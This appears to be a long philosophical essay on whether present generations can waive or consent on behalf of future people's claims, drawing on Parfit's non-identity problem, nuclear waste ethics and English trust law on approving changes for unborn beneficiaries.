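The claim could instead belong to a nation, or to humanity as a whole. Herstein's objection to treating generations as groups does not apply to nations, which can give their members a language, a culture and a sense of belonging. He also points out that a group can do well while its members do badly, as when a military unit wins a battle but loses most of its soldiers.

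A government can waive a claim that its nation holds against another country. If it forgives a foreign debt, for example, later citizens cannot demand the money. But if a nation owes it to itself to preserve its rivers, it both owes the obligation and holds the claim, so by waiving the claim it would be releasing itself.

The American philosopher Marcus Singer set out the problem with self-release in 1959, using three premises:

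1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.

Suppose you owe yourself £5. By the first two premises, you have a right to the money and can release yourself from paying it. But this contradicts the third premise, so Singer concluded that nobody can have duties to himself. Baehni (2023) explains the third premise by saying that we typically think duties are binding because someone else has the power to release us.

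The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had made the same point about governments in 1651. He argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law is not subject to the law, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". On Hobbes's view, if a nation's present government can cancel what the nation owes itself whenever it likes, the nation was never bound, so a government cannot release its nation at will from a binding obligation the nation owes itself.

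Many philosophers reject Singer's conclusion. The most popular response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, is that people do have duties to themselves but cannot waive them. Kantians, for instance, often believe in a duty of self-respect that nobody can waive. Other philosophers argue that people can release themselves from duties to themselves. Even if they are right, this would not help much here, because someone who can waive her duties to herself still cannot waive those she owes her neighbour.

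A defender of release might reply that communities often rescind their own resolutions, but rescinding a resolution does not cancel a debt to someone else. A town that has decided to hold its market on Tuesdays can move it to Fridays. Singer thought that "promises" to oneself were only statements of resolve, and the town's decision looks much the same. If the town has resolved to repay a loan, the council can rescind that resolution too, but the town will still owe the money.

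A community may freely rescind a resolution only if nobody else has a claim to what it resolved to do. Present residents may therefore rescind a resolution to keep a river clean if only they have a claim to the clean river, but they may not freely do so if future residents have a claim too. The fact that communities can rescind their resolutions does not show whether future residents have such a claim.

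A town's present residents may owe duties to the town even if future residents also belong to it and there is no outside creditor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* reports Jean-Jacques Rousseau's view that a sovereign people cannot owe obligations to itself, but that a citizen can owe duties to it, because each citizen is only a part of it. If a town includes everyone who will ever live there, its present residents are likewise only a part of it, so they cannot release themselves from duties to the whole by voting among themselves.

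A town that includes its future residents can never meet as a whole, so if only the whole town could waive an obligation owed to it, nobody could. Defining the town as its current residents would let it waive the obligation, but the obligation would then no longer be owed to a body that includes future residents. Constitutional theorists disagree about whether a people can exist across time and, if so, who may act for it.

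### If no one holds the claim

Beckerman denies that future people have rights, but he still thinks there are moral constraints on policies that may affect their interests. One way to understand these constraints is as impersonal duties.

If future people had no rights, the living would then be bound by a duty that nobody held a claim to, and even the people it protects could not later release the living from it. Outsiders can sometimes lift a duty, as a bankruptcy court does when it discharges a debt, but the living would have to show that they had that kind of authority.

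Agreement among the living may not end an impersonal duty for a further reason. On an impersonal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people should bring about the better state of affairs, whoever will live in it. If a poisoned lake is worse than a clean one, it is still worse after everyone has voted to poison it. The voters' wishes also count, so a factory beside the lake may be worth having if enough people want the work, but the damage must still be weighed against those wishes.

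An impersonal duty might also carry less weight than a duty of justice. Gheaus notes that if our duties concerning future people are not duties of justice, it is unclear whether they could justify forcing anyone to consume or pollute less. Palombella similarly worries that if people treat the protection of future generations as mere solidarity, they will put everything else they want ahead of it. The living might therefore be justified in setting such a duty aside more often, but like the hiker who broke into the cabin, they would not be released from it.

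In *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, Narveson goes further than Beckerman and denies that the living have any obligations to future generations. If he is right, and the living have no impersonal duties about the future either, there is nothing to waive.

### When several people share a claim

When several people are each owed a separate sum, each can forgive only their own. Suppose a water company owes £100 each to ten people, two of whom are alive and eight of whom are not yet born. The two living people can release the company from £200 of this debt, but it must still keep £800 for the other eight.

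Now suppose the company owes all ten people a dam to protect their valley from floods. If the two living people sign a release, the company must still keep the whole dam standing for the other eight, because they need all of it for protection. The same would be true if nine of the ten could sign.

The release affects only the two who signed it. If the company neglects the dam and it bursts, they cannot complain that the company wronged them, and they may have no claim to compensation. The eight who did not sign still have a claim.

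The timing may give the company more freedom. If none of the eight will be born for thirty years, they do not need the dam until then. The two living people could let the company remove the dam for ten years, provided the company was certain to rebuild it in time. They could not permit this if the river might cut a new channel and make rebuilding impossible.

The company might also offer to build each of the ten people a house above the flood line. If the houses protected everyone at least as well as the dam, this would revise the obligation. It would also make the obligation divisible, since the two living people could then turn down their houses and leave the company with eight to build.

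Whether one person's waiver reduces what must be provided depends on whether the benefit can be provided to each person separately. A government cannot provide a stable climate only for the people who have not waived their claim to it, so it has to limit emissions as much for one remaining claim-holder as for a million. By contrast, if a public fund owes every citizen a fixed yearly payment, including citizens not yet born, a living citizen who waives her payment reduces what the fund owes by exactly that amount, however many people are born later.

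## Whether future people can be treated as having consented

Future people who hold claims against the living cannot waive them before the living act. The living might still try to treat them as having consented, either because they would agree if asked (hypothetical consent) or because they will accept the act after it is done (retrospective consent).

In medicine, patients who would have consented to a treatment often do consent to it afterwards. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, describes a surgeon who operates on an unconscious heart patient to save his life. The patient would have agreed if he had been awake, and he probably will agree when he wakes up. Most people think the surgeon did nothing wrong. If they are right, perhaps a generation does nothing wrong when it takes risks on behalf of people who will later be glad that it did.

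### What each kind of consent would have to do

Hypothetical consent can end an obligation only if what a person would have said counts as much as what she actually says. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, doubt that it does. They argue that a friend who redecorates your living room while you are unreachable in the Himalayas violates your rights, even if she matches your taste and you would have agreed. They add that someone in the position of Feinberg's hiker may break into the cabin even if the owner had posted a sign forbidding it, so the owner's hypothetical consent is not enough to explain why the break-in is permissible.

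Retrospective consent does not change what the obligor owed when he acted. If a borrower misses a payment in March and the lender forgives it in June, the borrower no longer owes the money, but he still broke his obligation in March. An obligor who treats retrospective consent as a release in advance has to rely on a prediction that the other person will consent.

Magnusson doubts that later acceptance justifies even the surgeon's operation. Suppose the patient wakes up and objects because his religion forbids it. The surgeon could not have known this, and she still acted permissibly. If a later refusal does not make the operation wrong, it is hard to see how a later acceptance could make it right. Magnusson concludes that the surgeon's justification was her reasonable belief about what the patient would have said at the time.

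### How a policy can create the people it harms

Future people might not exist if earlier generations had acted differently, which seems to give them an unusual reason to accept what those generations did. Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, pointed out that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. He claimed that none of us would have existed if our parents had not conceived within a month of when they did. A policy that changes how people live also changes whom they meet and when they have children. The legal scholar Crespi describes how even small effects spread until the whole population consists of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. Parfit thought this would take a century or two. He asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

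In Parfit's case Depletion, a community chooses between conserving certain resources and using them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for two centuries. After that, for many centuries, people live much worse than people would have lived under conservation, because they have to find substitutes. But these later people would not have existed under conservation, and their lives are worth living. Parfit concluded that using up the resources is worse for nobody who ever lives.

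Another case concerns a risky energy policy. In the version in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017), a wealthy society can live slightly better by choosing this policy over a safe one. Toxic waste is then likely to leak five hundred years later and kill tens of thousands of people. These victims, too, would never have existed if the society had chosen the safe policy.

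The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices. It does not arise when the same people would exist either way. In another of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. He has harmed her in the ordinary sense, because she would otherwise have walked through the wood safely.

### Parfit's argument that they would waive their rights

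Perhaps a policy can violate people's rights without making them worse off. Parfit tested this idea with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. If her son has a right to a good start, nobody could have fulfilled it, so an objection based on that right would have to be that it is wrong to create someone with a right that cannot be fulfilled.

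In reply, Parfit cited a letter to *The Times* from a middle-aged man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born. The man was protesting against a politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He wrote that his early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living. Parfit argued that if anyone told this man that his mother had violated his rights, he could reply, "I waive this right." Parfit compared him to someone who has a right to privacy and proposes marriage. A person who accepts the proposal does not violate that right, because the proposer is glad of the acceptance and waives the right with respect to that person.

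If people living after Depletion knew the facts and were glad to be alive, they might waive their rights in the same way. Parfit added that "we cannot assume that this is how they would all react", so their rights may still be some objection to the policy. This qualification is important when a policy affects millions of people, because a few of them would probably refuse.

### The passenger and the surgeon

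The philosopher James Woodward replied to Parfit in 1986 with a case in which an airline refuses to sell a Black man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves the man's life, but the airline still wrongs him. Woodward concluded that a person's rights protect several distinct things, which we cannot add up into a single interest in being as well off as possible.

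Parfit's counter-example was a surgeon who amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life. She has not consented, but she can hardly complain that the surgeon violated her rights, since we can safely assume she would have agreed. Parfit thought the same was true of people who owe their worthwhile lives to a policy. Woodward answered that the surgeon, unlike the airline, violates no right. Hurley and Weinberg agree, but think this leaves the difference between the two cases unexplained.

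Their explanation is that the surgeon acts for the patient's sake, while the airline disregards the passenger's claim to equal treatment. A surgeon who operated on unconscious people merely to practise might wrong them even if they benefited. An airline's prejudice saves a life only by accident, whereas a government can know in advance that its policy will lead to particular people existing. But foreseeing a benefit is not enough to avoid wronging someone. If a plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her appearance, he wrongs her, even if he meant to benefit her and she comes to think he did.

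Hurley and Weinberg consider two ways to understand the claim that someone like the man who wrote to *The Times* consents retrospectively. One is to imagine offering him a choice between a life with hardships and no life at all. He would choose the life, but they compare the offer to a robber's threat, "Your life with a serious disability or your life!" If someone's wrongdoing leaves a person with only bad options, that person's choice of the better one does not excuse the wrongdoer.

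The other option is to say that the son consents simply by being glad that his mother had him. Hurley and Weinberg reply that gladness shows only that he is better off existing. They use one of Parfit's own claims against him. Parfit held that the son could be glad his mother had him and still accept that it would have been better if she had waited. Hurley and Weinberg argue that if gladness does not stop the son from making that judgement, it does not stop him from judging that his mother wronged him.

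This seems right about gladness, and Raz's account of powers gives a further reason. A waiver is a deliberate act, and being glad is not an act. The passenger may be thankful that he missed the flight and still sue the airline. But a risky policy wrongs the people it creates only if they had a claim against it, and the argument about gladness does not show that they did.

### Magnusson on children's rights

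Magnusson argues that every child has a right to be born into conditions that can meet its basic interests throughout childhood, including health, food, shelter, protection from abuse and adequate parental care. He does not think he has invented this right just to solve the non-identity problem, because existing children have rights to the same things.

On this view, parents who knowingly have a child in worse conditions wrong that child, even if they could not have had the same child in better conditions. Magnusson compares them to a man who promises to help paint a friend's house although he knows his heart condition rules out physical work. The man cannot help being unable to paint, but he should not have made the promise.

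Magnusson thinks appealing to the child's hypothetical consent is incoherent. The unconscious heart patient already had an interest in staying alive when the surgeon operated. But before conception nobody exists to have an interest in being born, and a possible child who is never conceived loses nothing.

Magnusson objects to predicted consent because an act can produce the acceptance that is supposed to justify it. Suppose a cult finds a man unconscious and brainwashes him into joining. The cult can be confident that he will approve afterwards, but this does not make the brainwashing permissible. Magnusson argues that existing also affects people's judgement. They get used to bad conditions, and when they try to imagine never having lived, they picture themselves missing out. Parents who rely on their child being glad later can therefore neglect their duties and expect forgiveness.

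Taken far enough, this argument would cast doubt on almost anyone's claim to be glad to be alive. Magnusson says he is unsure about going that far, but he needs only the claim that parents cannot justify violating a right by pointing to approval they had every reason to expect.

Magnusson's right also covers less than a critic of Depletion might want. In one version of that case, people living after the resources run out are about as well off as we are. In another, they are much better off than we are, though still worse off than other people would have been under conservation. Neither policy would violate Magnusson's minimum.

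### Parfit's and Boonin's counter-replies

Parfit later compared two women to show why appeals to rights could not solve the problem. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills them at forty. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have a child and Clare should wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, her child will have the same kind of life as Sarah's, so if Sarah does not violate her child's rights, neither does Clare. Parfit concluded that Clare's act is wrong because of the other child she could have had.

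Hurley and Weinberg can resist this conclusion because they hold that whether a parent takes a child's claims seriously depends partly on her motives and on whether she could easily do better. Clare, unlike Sarah, could easily have done better, so she may be negligent even though the two children have equally good lives. But it is hard to see why the complaint would belong to her actual child, since waiting would not have benefited him.

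The American philosopher David Boonin uses a similar case, in which Wilma could conceive a sighted child if she first took a daily pill for two months. She does not want to do this, so she conceives a blind child, Pebbles, instead. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019), Boonin argues that even if Pebbles had a right against this choice, Wilma could reasonably assume that Pebbles would waive that right if she could, or will waive it when she can, because Pebbles would not exist without the choice.

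Another philosopher, Rahul Kumar, had objected that the right belongs to "Wilma's child", meaning whichever child she has, and that no particular child can waive it. Boonin replied that a role cannot hold rights. If Pebbles herself holds the right, he saw no reason why she could not waive it.

Boonin may be correct that Pebbles could waive a right she holds. But he expects her to waive it because Wilma's choice was not worse for her, and Hurley and Weinberg deny that this settles the matter. The passenger could also forgive the airline, but the airline could not have justified refusing him the ticket on the ground that he would probably forgive it.

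Parfit and Boonin also draw opposite conclusions about what the living may do. Boonin accepts that an act that is worse for no one is not wrong. He admits that this is hard to believe of the risky energy policy, but thinks every other solution is less plausible. Parfit believed that the policy was wrong, and that its being worse for no one made no moral difference.

Parfit defended this belief by comparing two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The other would find women with a temporary condition that has the same effect and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year. The treatment would help particular children, whereas the advice would change which children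 are born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

Future people do not release the living from an obligation by being glad to exist, on either Boonin's view or Parfit's. If Boonin is correct, the living had no obligation to avoid the policy, so there was nothing to waive. If Parfit is correct, they should not have chosen it, even if everyone whose rights it might violate would waive those rights.

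### Why being glad to exist is a poor test of a policy

Suppose a government in 2030 chooses between a careful energy policy and a reckless one, and different people will live in 2400 depending on its choice. Under the careful policy, they would live long, healthy lives. Under the reckless one, most would be poor and many would die at forty, but all would have lives worth living. In either case, the people of 2400 would say they were glad that the government had chosen as it did, so their answer could not have helped it decide.

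The only policies that would clearly fail such a test are those that lead to lives not worth living, which is a very low standard. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have existed if the technician had done his job, so they have no reason to be glad that he didn't. But if a government's decision to bury waste in a dangerous place changed who was born, its victims would owe their existence to that decision, so the test would oddly excuse the government while condemning the technician.

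A defender of retrospective consent could ask a narrower question, such as whether people accept that the government treated them properly. This would be a better test, because someone can be glad to exist and still answer "no". But the government could not predict the answer just from knowing that people's lives would be worth living. It would have to consider what it owed them, which their consent was meant to make unnecessary.

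### Worse lives, unchangeable arrangements and extinction

How much retrospective consent can show also depends on what the policy does. After Depletion, people have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have existed. But they can look for substitutes, criticise their ancestors and decide whether to forgive them, so their consent or refusal would at least reflect their own judgement.

Suppose instead that the present generation sets up a form of government that nobody can ever change. People under it might be prosperous and say they approve of it. But if the government runs their schools, their approval may be like that of Magnusson's cult member. Even sincere approval makes no difference to how they live, because they would be under the same government if they refused.

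The non-identity problem helps the people who set up such a system less than it first appears to. A woman born in 2150 may owe her existence to the system being in place when her parents met, but she would still exist if someone abolished it in 2170. She can therefore be glad to exist and still complain that she cannot change her government.

Extinction leaves nobody to consent or complain. If governments judged policies only by how many people later complained about them, a policy that ended in extinction would rate as well as a careful one, and better than Depletion if even a few people complained about Depletion. Whether extinction wrongs anyone depends partly on how it comes about.

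Parfit imagines that we find a way to live for a thousand years that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Parfit does not identify anyone for whom this ending would be worse, but he thinks it would probably be very much worse than a future with people in it, because of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. Feinberg thought that a similar agreement never to have children would be a tragedy that violated nobody's rights.

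A catastrophe that kills everyone is different, because it wrongs the people it kills. If it happened in 2100, the dead would include many people who are children today and many not yet conceived. Today's adults cannot accept the risk on behalf of either group.

Some of the victims might owe their existence to the decision that led to the catastrophe. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman suggests that most victims of a nuclear war in 2150 would have been born even if governments had banned nuclear weapons in 2015, because weapons on submarines have little effect on who has children with whom. If Crespi is correct about how quickly small effects spread, far fewer of them would have been born. Velleman also denies that the victims' existing either way would be enough to show that the failure to ban the weapons harmed them, though he acknowledges that his argument rests on controversial assumptions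 about personal identity.

Besides killing people, the catastrophe prevents others from ever being born. On Magnusson's view, these people lose nothing, because they never exist. If it is wrong to prevent all later generations from existing, the reason must be either the claims of living people, such as the claim to be able to raise children that Gheaus defends, or an impersonal duty. Nobody's consent, hypothetical or retrospective, could waive an impersonal duty.

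### Nuclear waste and consent to risk

High-level nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, so any way of dealing with it exposes future people to some risk. One way to argue that they would agree to the risk is to show that it leaves them no worse off. MacLean and Brown describe a standard under which a policy is neutral if later generations face no greater risks than if we had never produced the waste. They add that people who accept this standard still disagree about how to interpret it.

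The non-identity problem affects this standard too. The particular people who live near a waste site in the year 5000 might not have existed if nobody had produced the waste, in which case they would not "otherwise" have faced any risks. The comparison makes sense only if it is about whoever lives there, much as Herstein speaks of types of future people.

Even when read that way, neutrality is not consent. If a chemical firm wants to store solvents beside your house and offers to remove an equally dangerous gas tank, your overall risk stays the same, but the firm still needs your consent. Neutrality may be a good reason to think a policy treats later people fairly, but then the fairness justifies the policy, and the claim that they would agree to it adds little.

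The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has for decades criticised geological disposal, the burial of the waste in deep underground repositories. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), which focused on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, she argued that burial disregards rights that living and later people share, including rights to due process, to equal treatment and to give or refuse informed consent. She also denied that anyone could trust precise predictions about whether a repository would contain the waste for 10,000 years. This is also a problem for hypothetical consent, because we cannot say whether later people would accept a risk unless we know roughly how large it is.

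The living are also badly placed to consent for later people, because they benefit from the decision. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, considers cases in which reducing the risk to either present or future generations increases the risk to the other. She asks whether a country should spend billions of dollars on securing its waste, or spend the money on present needs and assume that later generations will handle the waste better. The living can spend the money on themselves if they decide that later people would choose the cheaper option.

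In *Unsafe at any depth* (1994), Shrader-Frechette asks whether it is ethical to impose nuclear waste on people who have not consented to the risk and get little benefit from it. She also asks whether it is fair for most Americans to enjoy the electricity while Nevadans bear the risks. Nevadans could vote on the site, but their vote would not establish the consent of people living near it in the year 5000.

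Supporters of permanent disposal argue that it guarantees safety by isolating the waste. *Equity and Nuclear Waste-Disposal*, another of her essays, asks "safer for whom?" and concludes that permanent disposal is highly questionable, at least under the rules of the time. The main alternative is to keep the waste above ground, where later people could monitor it and decide for themselves whether to bury it. But they would also have to guard it and pay for repairs, and they have not consented to that either. Strictly requiring their consent would therefore rule out every option, including doing nothing with existing waste.

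Equal treatment is a more usable standard than hypothetical consent, because the living can meet it without claiming to know what future people would say. Shrader-Frechette, in *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice*, argues that the international bodies that set radiation standards endorse equal protection for all generations but support practices that discriminate against later ones. A government can discriminate by giving less weight to deaths the further off they are. Parfit calculated that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. A government that gave those later deaths the same weight would still impose a risk without consent, but it would at least treat future people as it treats its current citizens.

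## How trust and charity law changes obligations to the unborn

Nobody can ask the people of the year 5000 whether they accept a nuclear waste site, but courts quite often consent on behalf of unborn people in private trust cases.

In a trust, a settlor gives property to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries. These often include people who do not exist yet, such as grandchildren the settlor may later have. The trustees are the obligors, and the grandchildren will be claim-holders, though their claim is to money rather than clean air. Families often want to change the terms, usually to save tax, and the changes also bind grandchildren born later.

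### Why one unborn beneficiary can keep a trust going

In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), trustees were required by a will to hold some stock for a boy until he turned twenty-five. He asked for it at twenty-one, and the court let him have it because nobody else had a claim to it. Under the general rule named after the case, if all the beneficiaries of a trust are adults of sound mind, they can agree to end the trust and take the property, even against the settlor's wishes. The trustees owe their duties to the beneficiaries, so the beneficiaries can release them, much as a lender can forgive a debt.

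The rule works only if every beneficiary agrees. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then divides the capital among her grandchildren. She, her son and her four adult grandchildren all want to end it now. If the son, who is fifty-eight, could still father another child, their agreement is not enough, because that child would have a share and cannot yet agree to give it up.

A case from 1897 shows how strictly judges applied this. The trustees of a family estate wanted to borrow against it to pull down and rebuild some of its houses. Lord Justice Lindley thought the plan was sensible and that the beneficiaries would probably have agreed to it if they had all been known adults. But some were minors or had not yet been identified, so the court refused. Another judge added that the decision might have been different if the houses had been falling down.

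According to XXIV Old Buildings (2016), a set of London barristers' chambers, when a trust's class of beneficiaries can still gain members and its terms don't allow amendment, English trustees can ask a court for extra powers under a 1925 statute or ask it to consent for the unborn under a 1958 statute. Parliament passed the 1958 statute because judges had decided that they could not give such consent on their own authority.

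### Chapman v Chapman and the Act of 1958

That decision was *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), in the House of Lords. Sir Robert Chapman and his wife had put money in trust for their grandchildren. The family's three trusts were worth about £77,000, and would owe nearly £30,000 in estate duty when the couple died because some clauses let the trustees spend income on whichever grandchildren they chose. The adults wanted to remove those clauses and asked the court to agree on behalf of the three living grandchildren, aged seven, nine and twelve, and any born later.

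Lord Morton assumed that the change would benefit everyone concerned, but the House of Lords still refused it. The Lord Chancellor held that a court must see that trustees carry out a trust and may not alter one merely "because alteration is thought to be advantageous to an infant beneficiary". He allowed four exceptions, under which a court could convert a child's property from land to money or back, provide for a child's maintenance, rescue trust property in an emergency, and settle a genuine dispute on a child's behalf.

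In the court below, Lord Justice Denning had taken the much broader view that a court could rearrange the property of children and others who cannot decide for themselves whenever this was best for them and every adult agreed. The family's lawyers had to concede that if benefit were the only test, a court could overrule a living settlor who objected. The Lord Chancellor found this a strange way to carry out a trust. He also said he had been told that he once made an order of the kind he was now ruling out.

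*Chapman* shows the difference between benefiting future generations and having the authority to consent for them, which people often confuse. Everyone agreed that the change would leave the unborn grandchildren better off, but nobody in the courtroom had the authority to accept it on their behalf. The Lord Chancellor left it to Parliament to create that authority, remarking of his fellow judges that "it is even possible that we are not wiser than our ancestors".

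Lord Oaksey agreed only "with the greatest hesitation". Adults could end a trust for any reason, but a court could not change one for a child, even when the child's interests seemed to demand it. Politicians saw the same anomaly. In Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, one MP half-jokingly calls beneficiaries "victims" of their trusts. By 1958, the government's Law Reform Committee had reported on the problem and argued for reform (Hansard, 1958).

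As a result, the UK Parliament passed the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*. It allows a court, "if it thinks fit", to approve a change to a trust on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity, people who may later join a class of beneficiaries, and "any person unborn". The court may approve a change for someone only if it would benefit that person, with one narrow exception that does not concern the unborn as such.

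Under the Act, the court can consent only for beneficiaries who cannot decide for themselves. Any adult who can decide must give her own consent, and neither the judge nor the other beneficiaries can overrule her. If nine adult cousins want to break up a trust and a tenth refuses, they cannot break it up.

### What counts as a benefit

A financial gain for unborn beneficiaries does not guarantee that a court will approve a new trust arrangement. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964), an actuary's figures showed that the new arrangement was worth more to the unborn beneficiaries than the old one. Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas held that the court also had to ask whether those people, if they were competent and reasonable, would have made the bargain.

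The benefit also doesn't have to be financial. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), a settlor who had moved to Jersey wanted to move his trusts there to avoid tax. Denning, by then head of the civil side of the Court of Appeal, refused to approve the move on behalf of the children and the unborn. He thought that uprooting children from England just to save tax was not for their benefit. Clements and Abass (2018) note in *Complete Equity and Trusts* that courts have approved moving a trust abroad where the family had genuinely and permanently moved.

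This is a form of hypothetical consent, but a more limited one than philosophers usually discuss. The judge asks whether a sensible adult in the unborn person's position would take the offer, without having to guess what that particular person would want. He must also find that the offer would benefit her. He therefore cannot give her share to a poorer cousin out of kindness, even though a reasonable person might choose to do that with her own share.

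Most arrangements carry some risk, and two cases show how much of it a court may accept. In *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), where the outcome for a child was uncertain, the court held that it should be prepared to take a risk for a minor that an adult would take for herself. In *Re Cohen's Settlement Trusts* (1965), the family wanted to decide who would share the fund on a fixed date instead of at the death of a living beneficiary. A descendant born between that date and the death would have had a share under the old terms but nothing under the new ones. Mr Justice Stamp refused to approve the change because it could not benefit such a person.

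Suppose a family fund will go to whichever grandchildren are alive when their grandmother dies. A six-year-old gives up part of her share in return for a tax saving that will arise only if her grandmother lives another five years. She may lose by this, but a court can accept the risk for her because an adult might well accept it. Suppose instead that the family proposes to share the fund among the grandchildren alive in 2030. If the grandmother is still living in 2031, a grandchild born that year is certain to lose. The family cannot defend the proposal by arguing that another birth is unlikely, or that the grandchildren as a group will gain.

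In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), the High Court applied the same reasoning to a child who was very unlikely to exist. James Cayzer-Colvin was fifty-five and had two adult daughters. The arrangement would extend his family's trusts to 125 years and replace several rights to capital with rights to income for life. Any child he had in the next few months, before his elder daughter turned twenty-five, would lose a possible right to capital from one of the funds.

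The judge held that he had to assume this child would be born, "however unlikely that may be". He then weighed the child's loss against what it would gain from the father and sisters giving up similar rights in other funds, including a larger one. He also relied on both sisters wanting the change. The sisters were in nearly the same position as the unborn child, so their wishes are better evidence of what an absent person would accept than a government usually has.

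A rule that protects every possible person would be very demanding for governments to follow. Suppose an energy policy would make most people in 2400 richer but poison the water of people living near one river. Under the approach in the 1965 case, the majority's gains would not justify consenting on behalf of the people by the river. A government could argue that nobody knows which river will suffer, so everyone faces a small risk in return for a larger expected gain. That argument is closer to the 1959 case, but it is much weaker if the government already knows where it will put the waste.

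### How much of a trust a court may change

Courts use the 1958 Act to vary trusts but not to replace them. In a 1968 case, Mr Justice Megarry distinguished an arrangement that changes "the whole substratum of the trust" from one that achieves the trust's original purpose by other means. He thought the second could count as a variation even if it completely changed the trust's form.

In *Duke of Somerset v Fitzgerald* (2019), the High Court treated the substratum as the core of what the beneficiaries receive. The nineteenth Duke had set up a trust in 1971, mainly to support successive holders of the title. It was due to end in 2051, and he wanted to extend it and modernise its rules. The judge found that the trust's purpose had survived because dukes and their heirs would remain the main beneficiaries. The extension would let people born after 2051 share the fund with those born earlier.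 The judge called this a "theoretical disadvantage" and thought that the tax savings and the new limits on each duke's powers far outweighed it.

Courts apply the requirement that an arrangement not create a new trust loosely. The judge in *Swan* could name about one reported case, from 1964, in which a court had rejected an arrangement on that ground. But judges sometimes use the requirement to protect a beneficiary's freedom. Law Journals describes *Wright v Gater* (2011), in which a family wanted to control a young boy's inheritance until he was thirty. The judge found the plan too close to a new settlement and saw nothing in the boy's character to justify it. He approved a narrower plan that gave more weight to the boy's future autonomy.

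### Who may speak for the unborn

In *Swan*, one trustee had his own barrister and considered the arrangement purely from the point of view of the unborn. The Duke of Somerset's two professional co-trustees obtained a detailed legal opinion on whether his plan would benefit the unborn. Such representation makes it harder for a family to present what suits the living as good for everyone.

American law sometimes lets an ordinary beneficiary represent unborn beneficiaries. Under the virtual representation rule in the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, a person with a substantially identical interest in the question at issue may represent and bind an unborn person if the two have no conflict of interest.

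Suppose a trust benefits all of Grace's grandchildren, including any not yet born, and her grandson Tom is an adult. The trustees ask the family to approve their accounts for the last ten years. Tom has as much reason as an unborn cousin to catch any overcharging, so his approval can bind the cousin. If someone then proposes dividing the whole fund among the living grandchildren, Tom cannot consent on behalf of unborn cousins, because his share will be larger if they get nothing.

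The present generation is often in Tom's position. People alive today and people born in 2100 both want a waste store not to leak, so the living may represent future people well when choosing between two equally expensive designs. They cannot do so when choosing between a safe store and a cheaper, less safe one, because the living would keep the savings.

Judges sometimes approve a decision that leaves unborn people with nothing. In the High Court case *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors* (2024), the trustee wanted to pay all the money left in the trusts, about 7.5 million Australian dollars, to the settlor's adult children and grandchildren at once. The judge approved the plan even though younger and unborn descendants would get nothing and their barrister pointed out that it did not benefit them directly.

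The 1958 Act did not apply, because the trustee was using powers it already had under the trusts. The judge therefore had to ask only whether the trustee had really concluded that it should act, whether a reasonable trustee could reach that conclusion, and whether a conflict of interest had distorted it. The trustee could choose to pay the younger descendants, but they had no right to payment, and it had already planned to pay out everything to the adults by the end of 2026. The court's approval did, however, prevent them from later suing the trustee for breach of trust. The judge said he had written out his reasons partly so that the younger descendants could one day read why he had ended their interests.

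The trustee relied in part on an argument also made in debates about economic growth: making the adults richer might help their descendants too, because the adults said they intended to pass their wealth on. The judge gave this some weight, but observed that depending on independent trustees is different from depending on one's own parents or grandparents. The argument also weakens with time, since a parent may well leave money to her children but cannot ensure that any of it will reach people born two centuries later.

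### Charities and obsolete purposes

A charitable trust usually serves a purpose, such as relieving poverty, and has no fixed list of beneficiaries who could agree to end it. In this respect it is like an impersonal duty. Courts can nevertheless change its purpose under a doctrine called cy-près (Old French for "as near as possible"). Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes the traditional rule, which lets a judge revise a charity's terms only once they have become illegal or impossible to carry out.

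A charitable trust's purpose can become pointless while it is still possible to carry out. Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723, left half the income of a trust to be spent for ever on ransoming British slaves in Turkey and North Africa. That slave trade ended in the 1830s. Bryan Mullanphy of St Louis, who died in 1851, left money for poor travellers on their way to settle the American West, which was mostly settled within a few decades. Trustees could have kept saving the money in case either need returned. The Uniform Trust Code now allows a court to change terms that have become impractical or wasteful, and about half of American states have reformed their rules similarly.

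Lechterman uses these cases to ask how far donors may bind people who live after them. He starts from Jefferson's objection that the dead have no right to govern the living. Contemporary donors can accept one another's choices because each has the same freedom to give. Later people, however, cannot shape the donor's world in return. Lechterman calls the interest at stake generational sovereignty, the ability of each generation to live under rules it chooses.

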